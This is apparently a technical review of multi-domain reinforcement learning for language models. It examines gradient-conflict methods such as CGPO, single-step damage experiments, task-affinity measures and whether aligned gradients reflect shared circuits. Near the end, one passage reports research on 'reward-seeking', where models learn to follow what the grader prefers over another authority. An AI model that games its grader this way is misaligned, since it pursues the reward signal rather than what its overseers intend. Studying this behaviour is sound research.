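CGPO may simply take larger steps. Liang and colleagues scale each domain's gradient by its share of the mini-batch to keep the total movement comparable to that of a joint step. This works for plain gradient steps, but Adam divides out any constant factor in the gradient. Four Adam steps on quarter-sized gradients are therefore each about as long as one step on the full gradient. Together, the four steps could move the weights about twice as far as a joint step if they are orthogonal, and up to four times as far if they are aligned.

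The paper's training settings don't specify an optimizer, but Adam is the usual choice. Training rewards rose faster with CGPO than with joint training in all four domains, which could happen if CGPO had a higher effective learning rate. Liang and colleagues used the same nominal learning rate for every method, so their comparison can't rule this out.

The CGPO paper argues that step size is not the cause, because CGPO works with values of α close to 1. On the larger model, it averaged 58.15 with α = 0.9, 59.59 with 1.2 and 58.04 with 1.5, and all three beat FAMO. But α only rescales the total movement after the separate steps, so the test doesn't show how long those steps were.

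Another experiment kept the domains in a fixed order. The average fell from 59.59 to 58.48, which is still 1.9 points above joint training. Liang and colleagues conclude that random order is necessary for effective interaction between domains. However, about half of the drop comes from GPQA-diamond, and the fixed order scored higher than random order on MATH500 and WritingBench.

The experiment also doesn't isolate gradient agreement. For a fixed order of $A$ then $B$, the extra term splits into two parts:

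$$-\eta^2 H_B\, g_A = \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\langle g_A, g_B\rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(H_A\, g_B - H_B\, g_A\right).$$

The first part contains the whole push toward agreement. The second part depends on the order, and random ordering cancels it on average. The fixed-order model therefore got the same push toward agreement as the random-order model, so the experiment tests only whether the second part does harm.

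Liang and colleagues also report that CGPO helps more when domains conflict more. Its lead over FAMO was 1.3 points for math and code, which they call a moderate conflict, and 2.4 points for math and writing, which they call a high conflict. With six domains, including logic puzzles and questions about tables, the lead was 1.7 points.

They assigned these levels of conflict without measuring them. In TAC's measurements, math and code were the most opposed pair, though TAC did not include writing. In both two-domain comparisons, the largest gain was on AMC 2023, which has only 50 questions.

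### Results from other groups

Two other studies used CGPO as a baseline, and neither found a consistent benefit. The table shows how many points CGPO gained or lost relative to plain mixed training. The first row comes from Ding and colleagues, and the other two come from *One Step, One Lead*.

| Model | Math | Code | Question answering | Instructions | Writing or chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
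| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −2.9 | +1.4 | +0.4 | – | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.4 | +12.3 | – | 0.0 | −3.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +1.9 | −2.9 | – | −1.7 | +3.4 | +0.2 |

On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, CGPO averaged 65.30 and joint training 65.62. CGPO did worst in math, scoring 61.93 against 64.80 for joint training. Math was also the domain that suffered most from later training in the same study. CGPO reached its best validation score at step 630, and joint training at step 1,035. CGPO's earlier peak would be consistent with it taking larger steps, but one run of each method is weak evidence.

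On Qwen3-30B-A3B, CGPO averaged 45.28%, compared with 43.00% for plain GRPO. The whole gain comes from code, where GRPO had dropped below the untrained model. Modular gradient surgery raised the code score by almost the same amount but lowered the chat score. The two methods work very differently, so many changes to training might have prevented the drop in code, whether or not they brought the gradients into agreement.

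On Qwen3-8B-Base, CGPO averaged 35.28% and GRPO averaged 35.11%, both below GRPO with a KL penalty. Code and chat scores each rose on one of the two models in this study and fell on the other. Liang and colleagues' gains in code and writing may therefore depend on the model, the data or how each group implemented the method.

### What imposed agreement can show

If researchers found higher cosines after CGPO, they couldn't use them as evidence that the domains naturally have something in common, because the training itself favors weights where the gradients agree. A cosine of 0.3 between math and writing would measure agreement at the weights CGPO had reached. To learn how the two domains relate without CGPO's influence, researchers would need gradients from a model trained some other way.

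Some of the agreement could also come from shared formatting, as with DeepSeek's format reward. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, an answer in any domain gets a reward of −1 if its reasoning is not between the required tags. CGPO would favor gradients that agree because of the tags just as it would favor gradients that agree because of a shared reasoning skill.

CGPO could still help test whether higher alignment causes better transfer. Most of the evidence is correlational, because researchers measure the cosines that training happens to produce and compare them with scores. A method that changed only the alignment would let them test the causal claim experimentally.

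The version with four mixed chunks would be a useful control because it takes as many steps as CGPO, and the main difference is that each step covers all the domains instead of one. Researchers would also need to measure the cosines in both runs, at the same steps and on new prompts, for every pair of domains and every module. Ding and colleagues ran both joint training and CGPO, but they measured cosines only in the joint run.

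## Does the cosine predict damage? A test with repeated single steps

To test whether a gradient cosine predicts damage, researchers need to measure both for the same training steps, but few studies do. Ding and colleagues, for example, measured the near-zero cosine between math and question answering in one training run and the later drop in math performance in another.

*One Step, One Lead* tests this more directly by taking one training step on math and one on chat, measuring what the chat step did to math, and repeating this 32 times. Damage was no greater when the two gradients conflicted more, but it tended to be greater when the chat step reversed more of the math step's changes to the model's token probabilities.

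### The experiment

All 32 replicates start from the same weights of Qwen3-4B but use different prompts. Each one needs two math prompts and two chat prompts for training, two more math prompts for tracking token probabilities, and another two for measuring damage. The procedure is:

1. The model writes four answers to every math prompt, each at most 512 tokens long.
2. The researchers take one AdamW step on the two math training prompts.
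3. The updated model writes four answers to each chat prompt. A reward model scores them, and the researchers take a second AdamW step.
4. The researchers compute how likely the answers to the damage prompts are before and after the chat step. *Damage* is the rise in the average negative log-probability of the answers' tokens, so it is positive if the chat step made the answers less likely.

Calculating a cosine requires computing both gradients at the same weights, so the researchers also computed the chat gradient at the starting weights, reusing the chat answers and their rewards. They then converted each cosine $c$ into a conflict score, $\max(0, -c)$. A cosine of −0.2 gives a score of 0.2, while cosines of 0.1 and 0.6 both give zero.

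A second score, the module score, counts conflicts that cancel out in the total. It uses separate inner products for the attention weights, the MLP weights, the normalization weights and the output head, which converts the model's final activations into token probabilities. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the negative products, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the products. If attention contributes 3, the MLP −2 and the other groups 0, the total is positive, but the module score is 2/5, or 0.4.

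### Measuring a reversal

The third measure compares outputs instead of gradients. The researchers took the answers to the two tracking prompts and recorded the log-probability of every token at the start, after the math step and after the chat step. For token $i$, let $u_i$ be the change from the math step and $d_i$ the change from the chat step. The reversal score counts only tokens that became less likely and then more likely again:

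$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,u_i<0} (-u_i)\,\max(0, d_i).$$

Here is an example with three tokens:

| Token | Start | After math | After chat | $u$ | $d$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.00 | −1.20 | −1.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0.020 |
| Second | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.45 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Third | −2.00 | −2.10 | −2.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |

The score is 0.020/3, or about 0.007. The second token also reversed, but in the other direction, and the third moved in the same direction both times.

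A theorem in the paper connects these changes to the two weight updates, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Let $\varphi_i$ be the gradient of token $i$'s log-probability after the math step. To first order, $u_i$ is the inner product of $\varphi_i$ with $\delta_1$, and $d_i$ is its inner product with $\delta_2$. Multiplying the two and averaging over tokens gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i d_i = \delta_1^\top F\,\delta_2 + O(\eta^3), \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \varphi_i\varphi_i^\top,$$

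where $\eta$ is the size of the steps. The main term shrinks with the square of the step size and the error with its cube, so the approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

The *empirical Fisher matrix* $F$ gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model has two parameters, and $F$ weights the second four times as heavily as the first. The steps (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) are at right angles, but $\delta_1^\top F\,\delta_2$ is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so the second step partly reverses the first in the outputs. This curvature term depends on two consecutive steps, whereas the one in Ding and colleagues' account depends on a single edit.

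The theorem covers the average over all tokens, while the score covers only those that fell and then rose. In the table, the third token's product cancels the first's, so the average is (−0.020 − 0.005 + 0.020)/3, or about −0.002. The score could therefore be high even if the two steps agree overall.

### What went with damage

The researchers compared each measure with damage using rank correlations, which depend only on how the measures order the replicates.

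| Measure | Correlation with damage | Range after removing any one replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict over the whole gradient | −0.19 | −0.26 to −0.15 |
| Conflict by module | −0.22 | −0.31 to −0.16 |
| Reversal | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.49 |

The 95% interval for reversal runs from 0.05 to 0.69. The intervals for both conflict scores include zero, so the apparent link between more conflict and less damage may be chance. The correlation for reversal is 0.59 higher than for whole-gradient conflict (interval 0.05 to 1.06). Reversal probably predicted damage better in this setting, but the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The last column shows that no single replicate produced the result, but 32 new replicates could still give quite different correlations.

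The paper is inconsistent about the number of replicates. Its introduction reports that nine of 16 cosines were positive and that some of those replicates still had substantial damage. The appendix describes 32 replicates and uses all of them in the correlations. The 16 may be a subset or an earlier round, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the same share of all 32 cosines were positive, 18 replicates would have a conflict score of exactly zero. The score would then not distinguish weakly aligned gradients from strongly aligned ones, and the correlation for the raw cosine could be different.

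### Cancellation in the last block

The researchers also broke down the inner product for layer 35. Large positive and negative contributions, especially from the MLP weights, canceled, so the whole-gradient cosines were near zero in replicates with very different amounts of damage.

Ding and colleagues suspected this kind of cancellation in their own near-zero cosines. But taking it into account did not help predict damage here, since the module score did no better than the whole-gradient score. One reason may be that the module score puts all the MLP weights in one group, so it still misses conflicts between different MLP matrices. The separate contributions may also be mostly noise.

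The result also can't show that late layers are special, because the experiment included only one block, layer 35, the last of the model's 36 (numbered from zero). The researchers say they trained this block and the output head, with 100,930,816 weights in total. That is exactly the size of one Qwen3-4B block. The head alone has about 389 million weights, so the total can't include it, and the experiment may have covered only the block.

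### Was it a fair test of the cosine?

Each gradient came from two prompts with four answers each, and noise from such small batches pulls a measured cosine toward zero. The noise in the chat gradient matters less than usual, because the chat step followed that same noisy gradient. The math gradient is the larger problem, because it came from two prompts and the damage was measured on two others. It may have contained little information about math in general.

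Some of the math gradients were not GRPO gradients. When all four answers to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO gives them advantages of zero. The researchers instead gave them a coefficient of 1, which makes all four more likely even if they are all wrong. On a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, all four answers would earn the same reward in about 66% of cases. Averaged over many samples, the gradient from such a prompt is close to zero, so in a sample of four it is mostly noise. The researchers don't report how many prompts this affected.

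The definition of damage is also a poor match for the cosine, so even a perfectly measured cosine might not predict it. The math gradient makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, but the damage measure counts any fall in likelihood as harm. Suppose one of four equally long answers is right, and the chat step raises its average log-probability per token by 0.1 while lowering that of the three wrong answers by 0.1. The measured damage is then 0.05, even though the model has improved at math.

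The chat step also included some of the math gradient, because the researchers kept Adam's running averages from the math step, as normal training would. With their settings, the average gradient behind the second step was about 47% math and 53% chat. Weights whose two gradients were equal and opposite barely moved. Conflict could therefore reduce the size of the second step, which might help explain why the replicates with more conflict did not show more damage.

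The reversal score has problems too. In the table, the whole score comes from the first token, which the chat step made more likely, and that lowers damage. If the chat step exactly undid the math step, the model would return to the weights that generated the answers. On average, those answers are about as likely under those weights as they can be, so damage would tend to be negative. A positive correlation between reversal and damage therefore needs another explanation. Both may be higher in replicates where the steps changed the outputs more. Comparing damage with the overall size of the changes, or with the score for tokens that fell twice, would test this.

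The reversal score also requires the outputs after the chat step, when any damage has already happened, so it can help explain damage but can't forecast it. It would be fairer to compare it with another measure taken after the step, such as the change in likelihood on the tracking prompts.

With 32 replicates, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between the conflict score and damage between about −0.5 and 0.2. A conflict score from a handful of prompts is therefore unlikely to be a good warning that the next step will make the model's math answers less likely. The result provides little evidence about cosines from large batches, accuracy, or pairs such as math and code.

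### Predicting rebounds during training

To prevent reversals, a training method has to predict them before the second step. The researchers tested whether this was possible in eight further runs, using the tokens in the chat answers. Among tokens that became less likely in the math step, 57.8% became more likely in the chat step. Ranking the tokens by how much less likely they had become gave an ROC-AUC of 0.567, which is the chance that a token that rebounded ranks above one that did not. A ranking based on estimated curvature scored 0.498, no better than guessing.

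Most of that gap may come from the choice of direction. In three of the runs, the researchers replaced the raw math gradient in the curvature estimate with the actual Adam step. This raised the estimate's score from 0.508 to 0.549, close to the simpler ranking's 0.557. The estimate still requires more computation than the simpler ranking, which needs only the previous checkpoint.

Measurement error could also produce some of the rebounds. Both changes use the log-probability after the math step, so if that value is slightly too low, the token appears to fall and then recover. If the true log-probability stayed constant and the three measurements had independent errors of the same size, an apparent rise would follow two thirds of the apparent falls. Such errors are plausible because the calculations used bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Recomputing the probabilities in higher precision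 would show how much they matter.

The training method, also called One Step, One Lead (OSOL), gives one randomly chosen domain extra weight at each step. It then slightly lowers the GRPO coefficients of tokens in that domain that became less likely in the previous step, with larger reductions for larger falls in probability. OSOL averaged 48.2% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2.6 points above modular gradient surgery. On Qwen3-8B-Base it averaged 37.4%, and 36.0% without the token correction. Assigning the corrections at random cut the average to 18.4%, below the untrained model's 22.4%. This drop is surprisingly large because OSOL keeps the spread of the corrections at only 3% of the spread of the coefficients. The drop suggests that training became unstable, so the comparison is weak evidence that ranking tokens by their fall in probability matters.

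### Earlier forecasts from image tasks

The idea of using gradients to predict which tasks help each other is older than RLVR. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect of a step directly. They took a trial step on task $i$, recomputed the loss on task $j$, and defined the *affinity* of $i$ for $j$ as

$$Z_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after the step on } i)}{L_j(\text{before})}.$$

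If a step on one task lowers another's loss from 2.0 to 1.9, the affinity is 0.05. Unlike a cosine, affinity can change when the two tasks swap roles, and it includes the effect of curvature over the step.

Fifty and colleagues averaged the affinities over a training run and used them to decide which tasks should share a network. For nine attributes of faces in photos, these groups gave more accurate predictions than groups based on gradient cosines. For five tasks on indoor scenes, the two methods did equally well. Choosing by affinity also gave seven of the nine face attributes a better-than-average training partner, but it gave one of the other two the worst partner.

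The best groups depended on the training settings. Groups selected at double the learning rate were 1.2 to 3.2% less accurate than the best groups when used at the original rate. Affinities also changed during training. In the first steps they were positive and similar for all tasks, much like the alignment scores early in TAC's runs.

Later work still uses affinity. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) tracks approximate affinity during training and updates groups of tasks in turn. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) estimates affinity from the inner product of one task's gradient and another task's update, but cautions that such scores may differ in scale from the actual gains.

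Two other studies found that the cosine predicted little about accuracy. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a design close to the single-step test. They started from the same half-trained image classifier, took one step on a target task combined with others, and measured the change in validation accuracy. The change was not strongly related to the gradient cosine, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting gradient can reduce overfitting. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the other tasks with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

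Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) followed whole training runs in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*. They trained image classifiers on three target tasks alongside varying sets of other tasks, and averaged the cosine over 200 batches to reduce noise. More gradient conflict was associated with a more sharply curved loss but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For one target task, recognizing kinds of fish, the set of other tasks with the most conflict gave the best accuracy.

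Their cosine compares the target's gradient with the sum over all tasks, including the target itself. If the gradients were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with 20, so it depends partly on the number of tasks. Even so, the result is harder to attribute to noise than the one in *One Step, One Lead*.

These failures probably occurred because the first-order argument predicts the loss on the data used to compute the gradients, while both studies measured accuracy on new images. This difference may not always matter, since Fifty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between affinities on training images and on validation images.

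### Other evidence from language models

For language models, Yang and colleagues found that the domains with the best-aligned gradients were also among the most helpful to train on, but they did not report a correlation across pairs. *Geometry Conflict* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible predictors of forgetting as Qwen3 models learned a series of tasks through supervised training, not reinforcement learning. The length of the weight edits had a rank correlation of 0.48 with forgetting, although Wu and colleagues found that gradient length predicted gains across tasks poorly in reinforcement learning. Gradient cosines were more closely related to overall performance than to forgetting.

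The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.59, compares each new edit with the accumulated change to the model. For a layer's edit $\Delta$, it uses the matrix $\Delta^\top\Delta$, which records the input directions that the edit affects and how strongly. An edit and its exact opposite have the same matrix, so this measure can't detect opposition. Its success suggests that where an edit acts relative to earlier training can matter, whether or not the edits oppose each other. However, forgetting and the accumulated change may both grow as a model learns more tasks, which would raise the correlation.

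Cosines have been more useful for choosing individual problems within math. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, repeatedly selected the 10% of training problems whose gradients best matched those of validation problems. After 1,000 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3% on the two target tests, compared with 69.4% after training on all the problems. It also learned 2.66 times faster, measured in training steps. The cosine therefore provides some information about which problems help, but the experiment did not test whether negative cosines predict harm or whether the method works across domains.

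*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why similarity between tasks might not be enough. It models an answer in two stages: the model picks a strategy, then uses it to produce an answer. Training on one task changes the model's preferences among strategies, and these changes carry over to prompts with similar features. Whether they help depends on which strategies work for the new task and which ones the model already favored. A preference can therefore spread to a similar task even if it is wrong for that task. A gradient cosine could in principle detect this, because it also depends on the second task's rewards, but only if the model samples answers that show which strategies succeed.

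## Do aligned gradients mean shared circuits? Evidence from solution methods within math

Two domains might not share a circuit even if the cosine between their gradients predicted transfer well. The closest direct evidence comes from within a single domain, math, where one problem often has several known solutions.

### Two ways to solve the same problem

Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* that two correct answers have similar gradients if they use the same underlying reasoning, and only weakly aligned gradients if they don't. Their training method, which is based on this idea, gives a correct answer extra reward when its gradient resembles that of an expert's solution to the same problem.

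To check the hypothesis, they took six training problems with more than one well-known solution method. They collected the model's correct answers, sorted them by method, and averaged each group's cosine with the expert solution. In one problem, the points (0, 0), (*a*, 11) and (*b*, 37) are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the task is to find *ab*. The expert solution treats (*a*, 11) and (*b*, 37) as complex numbers and rotates one by 60 degrees to get the other. The alternative sets the three side lengths equal and solves the resulting equations.

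| Problem | Expert's method | Alternative method | Cosine, expert's method | Cosine, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | Complex rotation | Distance equations | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Number bases in which 17 divides 97 | Modular arithmetic | Trying every case | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| When √(n² + 85n + 2017) is a whole number | Completing the square | Quadratic substitution | 0.46 | 0.14 |
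| Surface area of a cube from three corners | Vector cross product | Coordinate geometry | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Even numbers from 4000 to 7000 with four different digits | Cases by digit | Inclusion–exclusion | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Ways to pick chairs in a circle with no two adjacent | Recurrence | Burnside's lemma or complement | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.45 | 0.13 |

On average, the cosine was about 3.5 times higher when the answer used the expert's method, and the gap appeared in all six problems.

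The measurement covers only the model's final step, though. The output layer turns the last hidden state (the model's internal representation of the text so far) into a probability for every next token. For each token of an answer, Zheng and colleagues took the gradient of the loss with respect to that hidden state and multiplied it, entry by entry, by the hidden state. They averaged the results over up to 768 tokens, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers for their larger model. This vector leaves out the gradients of the attention and MLP weights, where a reasoning circuit would be. It also isn't weighted by advantages, so it is not a policy gradient.

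Shared vocabulary could explain much of the gap, because the gradient at the output layer depends directly on which tokens the answer contains. In the triangle problem, the rotation method produces text full of *i* and √3/2, while the distance method produces squares such as 121 and 1,369. Zheng and colleagues argue that surface features are an unlikely explanation because different derivations contain different intermediate tokens and therefore different prediction errors, but a vocabulary effect would come from those same token differences. A better control would keep the method but rewrite the answer in another language or with other variable names. If the cosine stayed high, vocabulary would not be the main cause.

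The answers also came from training runs that rewarded this cosine. On the larger model, the average cosine among correct answers rose from 0.10 to 0.42 over 400 steps. If the expert's method became more common during training, more of the answers that used it would come from late in the run, when cosines were generally higher. Comparing the two methods at a single checkpoint would remove this problem.

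### What a cosine measures in one layer

Even a perfect measurement of the weight gradients could miss a shared circuit. Consider a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $z = Wh$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of one token's loss with respect to $z$, often called the *output error*. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $h_j$ and adds the result to $z_i$, so the loss changes with that weight at a rate of $\delta_i h_j$. For two tokens with errors $\delta$ and $\delta'$ and inputs $h$ and $h'$, the inner product of the weight gradients is

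$$\sum_{i,j} (\delta_i h_j)(\delta'_i h'_j) = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h\cdot h').$$

Each gradient's length is likewise the length of its error times the length of its input. Dividing by the lengths gives

$$\cos(\text{gradients}) = \cos(\delta,\delta')\times\cos(h,h').$$

If the errors have a cosine of 0.3 and so do the inputs, the gradients have a cosine of only 0.09. If the errors are identical but the inputs are orthogonal, the gradient cosine is zero. Two cosines of −0.5 give a gradient cosine of +0.25, so the gradient cosine can be positive even when the errors point in partly opposite directions and so do the inputs.

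Suppose the same attention head checks answers in math, by comparing a computed number with the number the problem asks for, and in code, by comparing a program's output with the expected output. If the model represents these quantities in different directions, the head's inputs from the two domains will have a low cosine similarity, and so will the gradients of the weights that read them. Switching off the head would still break checking in both domains. Arguably, the domains then share only the part of the circuit after the head reads its inputs, but a whole-model cosine would not show even this partial overlap.

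A domain gradient combines the gradients of many tokens, so the inner product of two domain gradients is a weighted average of the inner products between token gradients, over all pairs with one token from each domain. In general, this average can't be calculated from each domain's average error and average input. For example, suppose a layer has one weight, and one token has an error and input of +1 while another has an error and input of −1. Each token's gradient is 1, so the average gradient is 1, although the average error and average input are both zero.

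Zheng and colleagues derive a product rule for averages at the output layer, with a remainder that is small if the tokens are similar. The tokens of a long answer usually differ, so the remainder could be large. Zheng and colleagues also argue that their vector gives nearly the same cosines as the output layer's weight gradients, but this does not always hold. Suppose one answer's hidden state and gradient are both (1, 1), and another's are both (1, −1). The entry-by-entry products are (1, 1) for both answers, so their cosine is 1. But the hidden states are orthogonal, so the weight gradients are orthogonal too.

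### Alignment without shared reasoning

Anything that raises the reward in two domains can align their gradients, whether or not it involves reasoning. The simplest case is answer format. Suppose a model has three weights, and the first controls whether it puts its answer between the required tags. If the math gradient is (4, 3, 0) and the code gradient is (4, 0, 3), their cosine is 0.64, but it would be zero without the first weight.

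Format matters less for accuracy once a model can follow it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to teach small models to choose the best move in Tic-Tac-Toe. As a control, they forced untrained models to use the required answer template. Those models chose the best move in 0.4% to 8.0% of cases, compared with 27% to 76% for the trained ones, so formatting alone could not account for the improvement. Learning the format could still dominate the gradient early in training.

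Answer length can have a similar effect if every domain counts an unfinished answer as wrong.

Another possible cause is confidence. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and one wrong answer with probability 0.4. Doubling the scores behind these probabilities makes the model more confident and raises the probability of the right answer to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The same change would help equally in math, code and logic, without teaching the model anything new about them. In a domain where the right answer starts at 0.4, it would lower that probability to 0.31. Two domains could therefore conflict just because the model's most likely answer is usually right in one and wrong in the other.

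Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, observed such a change in small models that they trained from scratch on puzzle games. Before reinforcement learning, the models split their choices between options, as the players in their training data had done. Reinforcement learning made them consistently choose whichever option the reward favored.

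A model might also learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Every domain's gradient would strengthen this habit, while only training on code would strengthen a skill specific to code. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy mathematical model, predicts that more varied training makes this *reward-seeking* more likely. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant in the toy model even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait like this more common.

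It is still unclear how much reward-seeking real models learn. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models what their grader preferred and what another authority preferred, then tracked which preferences the models followed at different stages of reinforcement learning. Later versions followed the grader's more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore align math, code and logic gradients, but it can't be assumed in a given model.

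### Shared circuits without alignment

Two domains can share circuits even when their gradients have a low cosine similarity. GRPO cancels what right and wrong answers have in common, so a skill that works equally well in all of them adds little to the gradient. Suppose every answer to a hard math problem includes a competent check, and the wrong answers fail because of a bad first step. The math gradient will then mostly affect how the model takes first steps. If a model trained on logic problems is still learning to check its work, its gradient will affect checking, and the two gradients may be orthogonal even though both domains use the same attention heads for checking.

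As a model gets better at a domain, the gradient becomes harder to measure because each right answer has a smaller advantage (0.26 when 15 of 16 answers are right). Noise then biases the measured cosine toward zero, regardless of how much the domains have in common.

Two domains can also push the same circuit in opposite directions. With a tight length limit, math training might reward a model for committing to an answer sooner, while logic puzzles with many dead ends might reward it for backtracking more often. The two gradients would then conflict in any component that controls backtracking.

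### Components for checking and backtracking

To find out which components a model uses, interpretability researchers intervene on its activations.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied what makes a model reconsider an answer. They tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on three math datasets and two multiple-choice datasets covering science and general knowledge. In 84% to 89% of its attempts, each model reached only one distinct answer but proposed it about five to nine times before stopping.

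After each proposed answer, the researchers added a sentence in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the model's activations separately for high and low ratings, and used the difference between the two averages as a *confidence direction*. Within each model, the directions from any two datasets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Some of that similarity may come from the added sentence, which was the same for every dataset.

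Intervening on the direction gives stronger evidence. Adding it to the activations right after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next token was a backtracking word, such as "Wait", by 0.22 to 0.34. Subtracting it raised that probability by 0.36 to 0.42. Each model's most effective direction came from a math dataset and was tested on answers from all five datasets. The same direction therefore affects backtracking in math, science and general knowledge. The study does not cover code or logic puzzles, and finding a shared direction does not identify a shared circuit, since many components could write to it or read from it.

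In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 short tasks. Twenty of the tasks test arithmetic, logic and code, which the researchers group as formal reasoning. The rest test language, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

Every problem comes in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by how strongly the model's answer depends on that activation. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between tasks. The overlap averaged 14.2% between two formal tasks and 3.1% between a formal task and one from another group.

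They then tested whether these neurons affect accuracy. While a model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of neurons selected for a different task with those from the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.0 points when both tasks were formal, and by 3.0 points when the neurons were selected for a formal task but the model was working on a non-formal one.

This is good evidence that arithmetic, logic and code share components that affect the answer. Han and colleagues also report that math and code share far more neurons than math and physical reasoning do. But the 14.2% includes pairs of near-duplicates, such as addition in digits and addition in words, so the overlap between math and code alone may be lower. The intervention also feeds misleading information into the neurons. When the researchers instead silenced the same neurons in one of the models,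 performance on formal tasks fell by only 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 for the misleading activations.

The contrast depends on selecting few neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap across all four groups was 14.1% within groups and 10.2% between groups. High overlap between broad sets of active neurons, like the overlap Ding and colleagues found for math and question answering, is therefore weak evidence of a shared specialized circuit.

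The tasks require an immediate answer with no written reasoning, so they provide no evidence about checking or backtracking. Some of the shared neurons may just help write a number, since every addition problem and many of the code problems have numeric answers.

Two other studies found important components within or across domains:

- *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) located attention heads for three roles in logical deduction, using artificial problems. Switching off the heads for all three roles reduced the models' reasoning performance to nearly zero, and the same heads mattered on two established logic benchmarks. All the tests were in logic.
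- *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) identified neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that math and logic have in common. Removing them from the last six layers made the model worse at predicting text in both domains than removing random neurons did. That could reflect damage to reasoning or to more general language skills.

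### Does reinforcement learning strengthen them?

Most of the evidence suggests that training for reasoning builds on existing components. Lee and colleagues found that their verification heads already affected checking before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a similar result for backtracking. The researchers computed a direction from a base model's activations and added it to a version fine-tuned for reasoning, which made that version backtrack more. The direction does not correspond to words such as "Wait", so it probably represents something more abstract.

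*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the probabilities of the model's final outputs, without changing how the model represents reasoning errors internally. Nagar and Tan likewise found that GRPO changed which Tic-Tac-Toe concepts stood out in the model, without adding or removing information about them. In a middle layer, training made the stage of the game much more prominent and whose turn it was much less prominent. Strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained weakly represented.

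Some evidence suggests that training also produces new features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked reasoning-related internal features during a training run in math. Most of the features that grew stronger were already present in the base model, but 13 rose from near zero. None of these studies shows whether reinforcement learning strengthens the same components for math, code and logic.

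*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, a study of written reasoning by Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, addresses that question more directly. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on constraint puzzles and tested it on hard math. Supervised training on puzzles raised the share of math problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts by seven percentage points, and reinforcement learning on puzzles added six more.

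Maniparambil and colleagues also labeled the steps in the model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning produced longer chains of computing and verifying, but less backtracking and fewer new hypotheses. When they added a reward for unusual correct answers, these exploratory steps returned and the math score rose by another seven points. Puzzle training can therefore strengthen one habit that helps in math while weakening another. A single cosine between puzzle and math gradients would combine both effects, so it could be near zero even if both were large. The labels describe only the text, so it remains untested whether the same internal components produce these habits in both domains.

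### Random rewards as a control

To separate shared reasoning from other causes of alignment, researchers need rewards that carry no information about correctness, such as a coin flip for each answer. If the coin flips are independent of the answers, every answer in a GRPO group has the same expected advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so each answer's expected advantage is zero, and so is the expected gradient before clipping. Like shuffled rewards, coin flips can therefore provide a chance level for the cosine.

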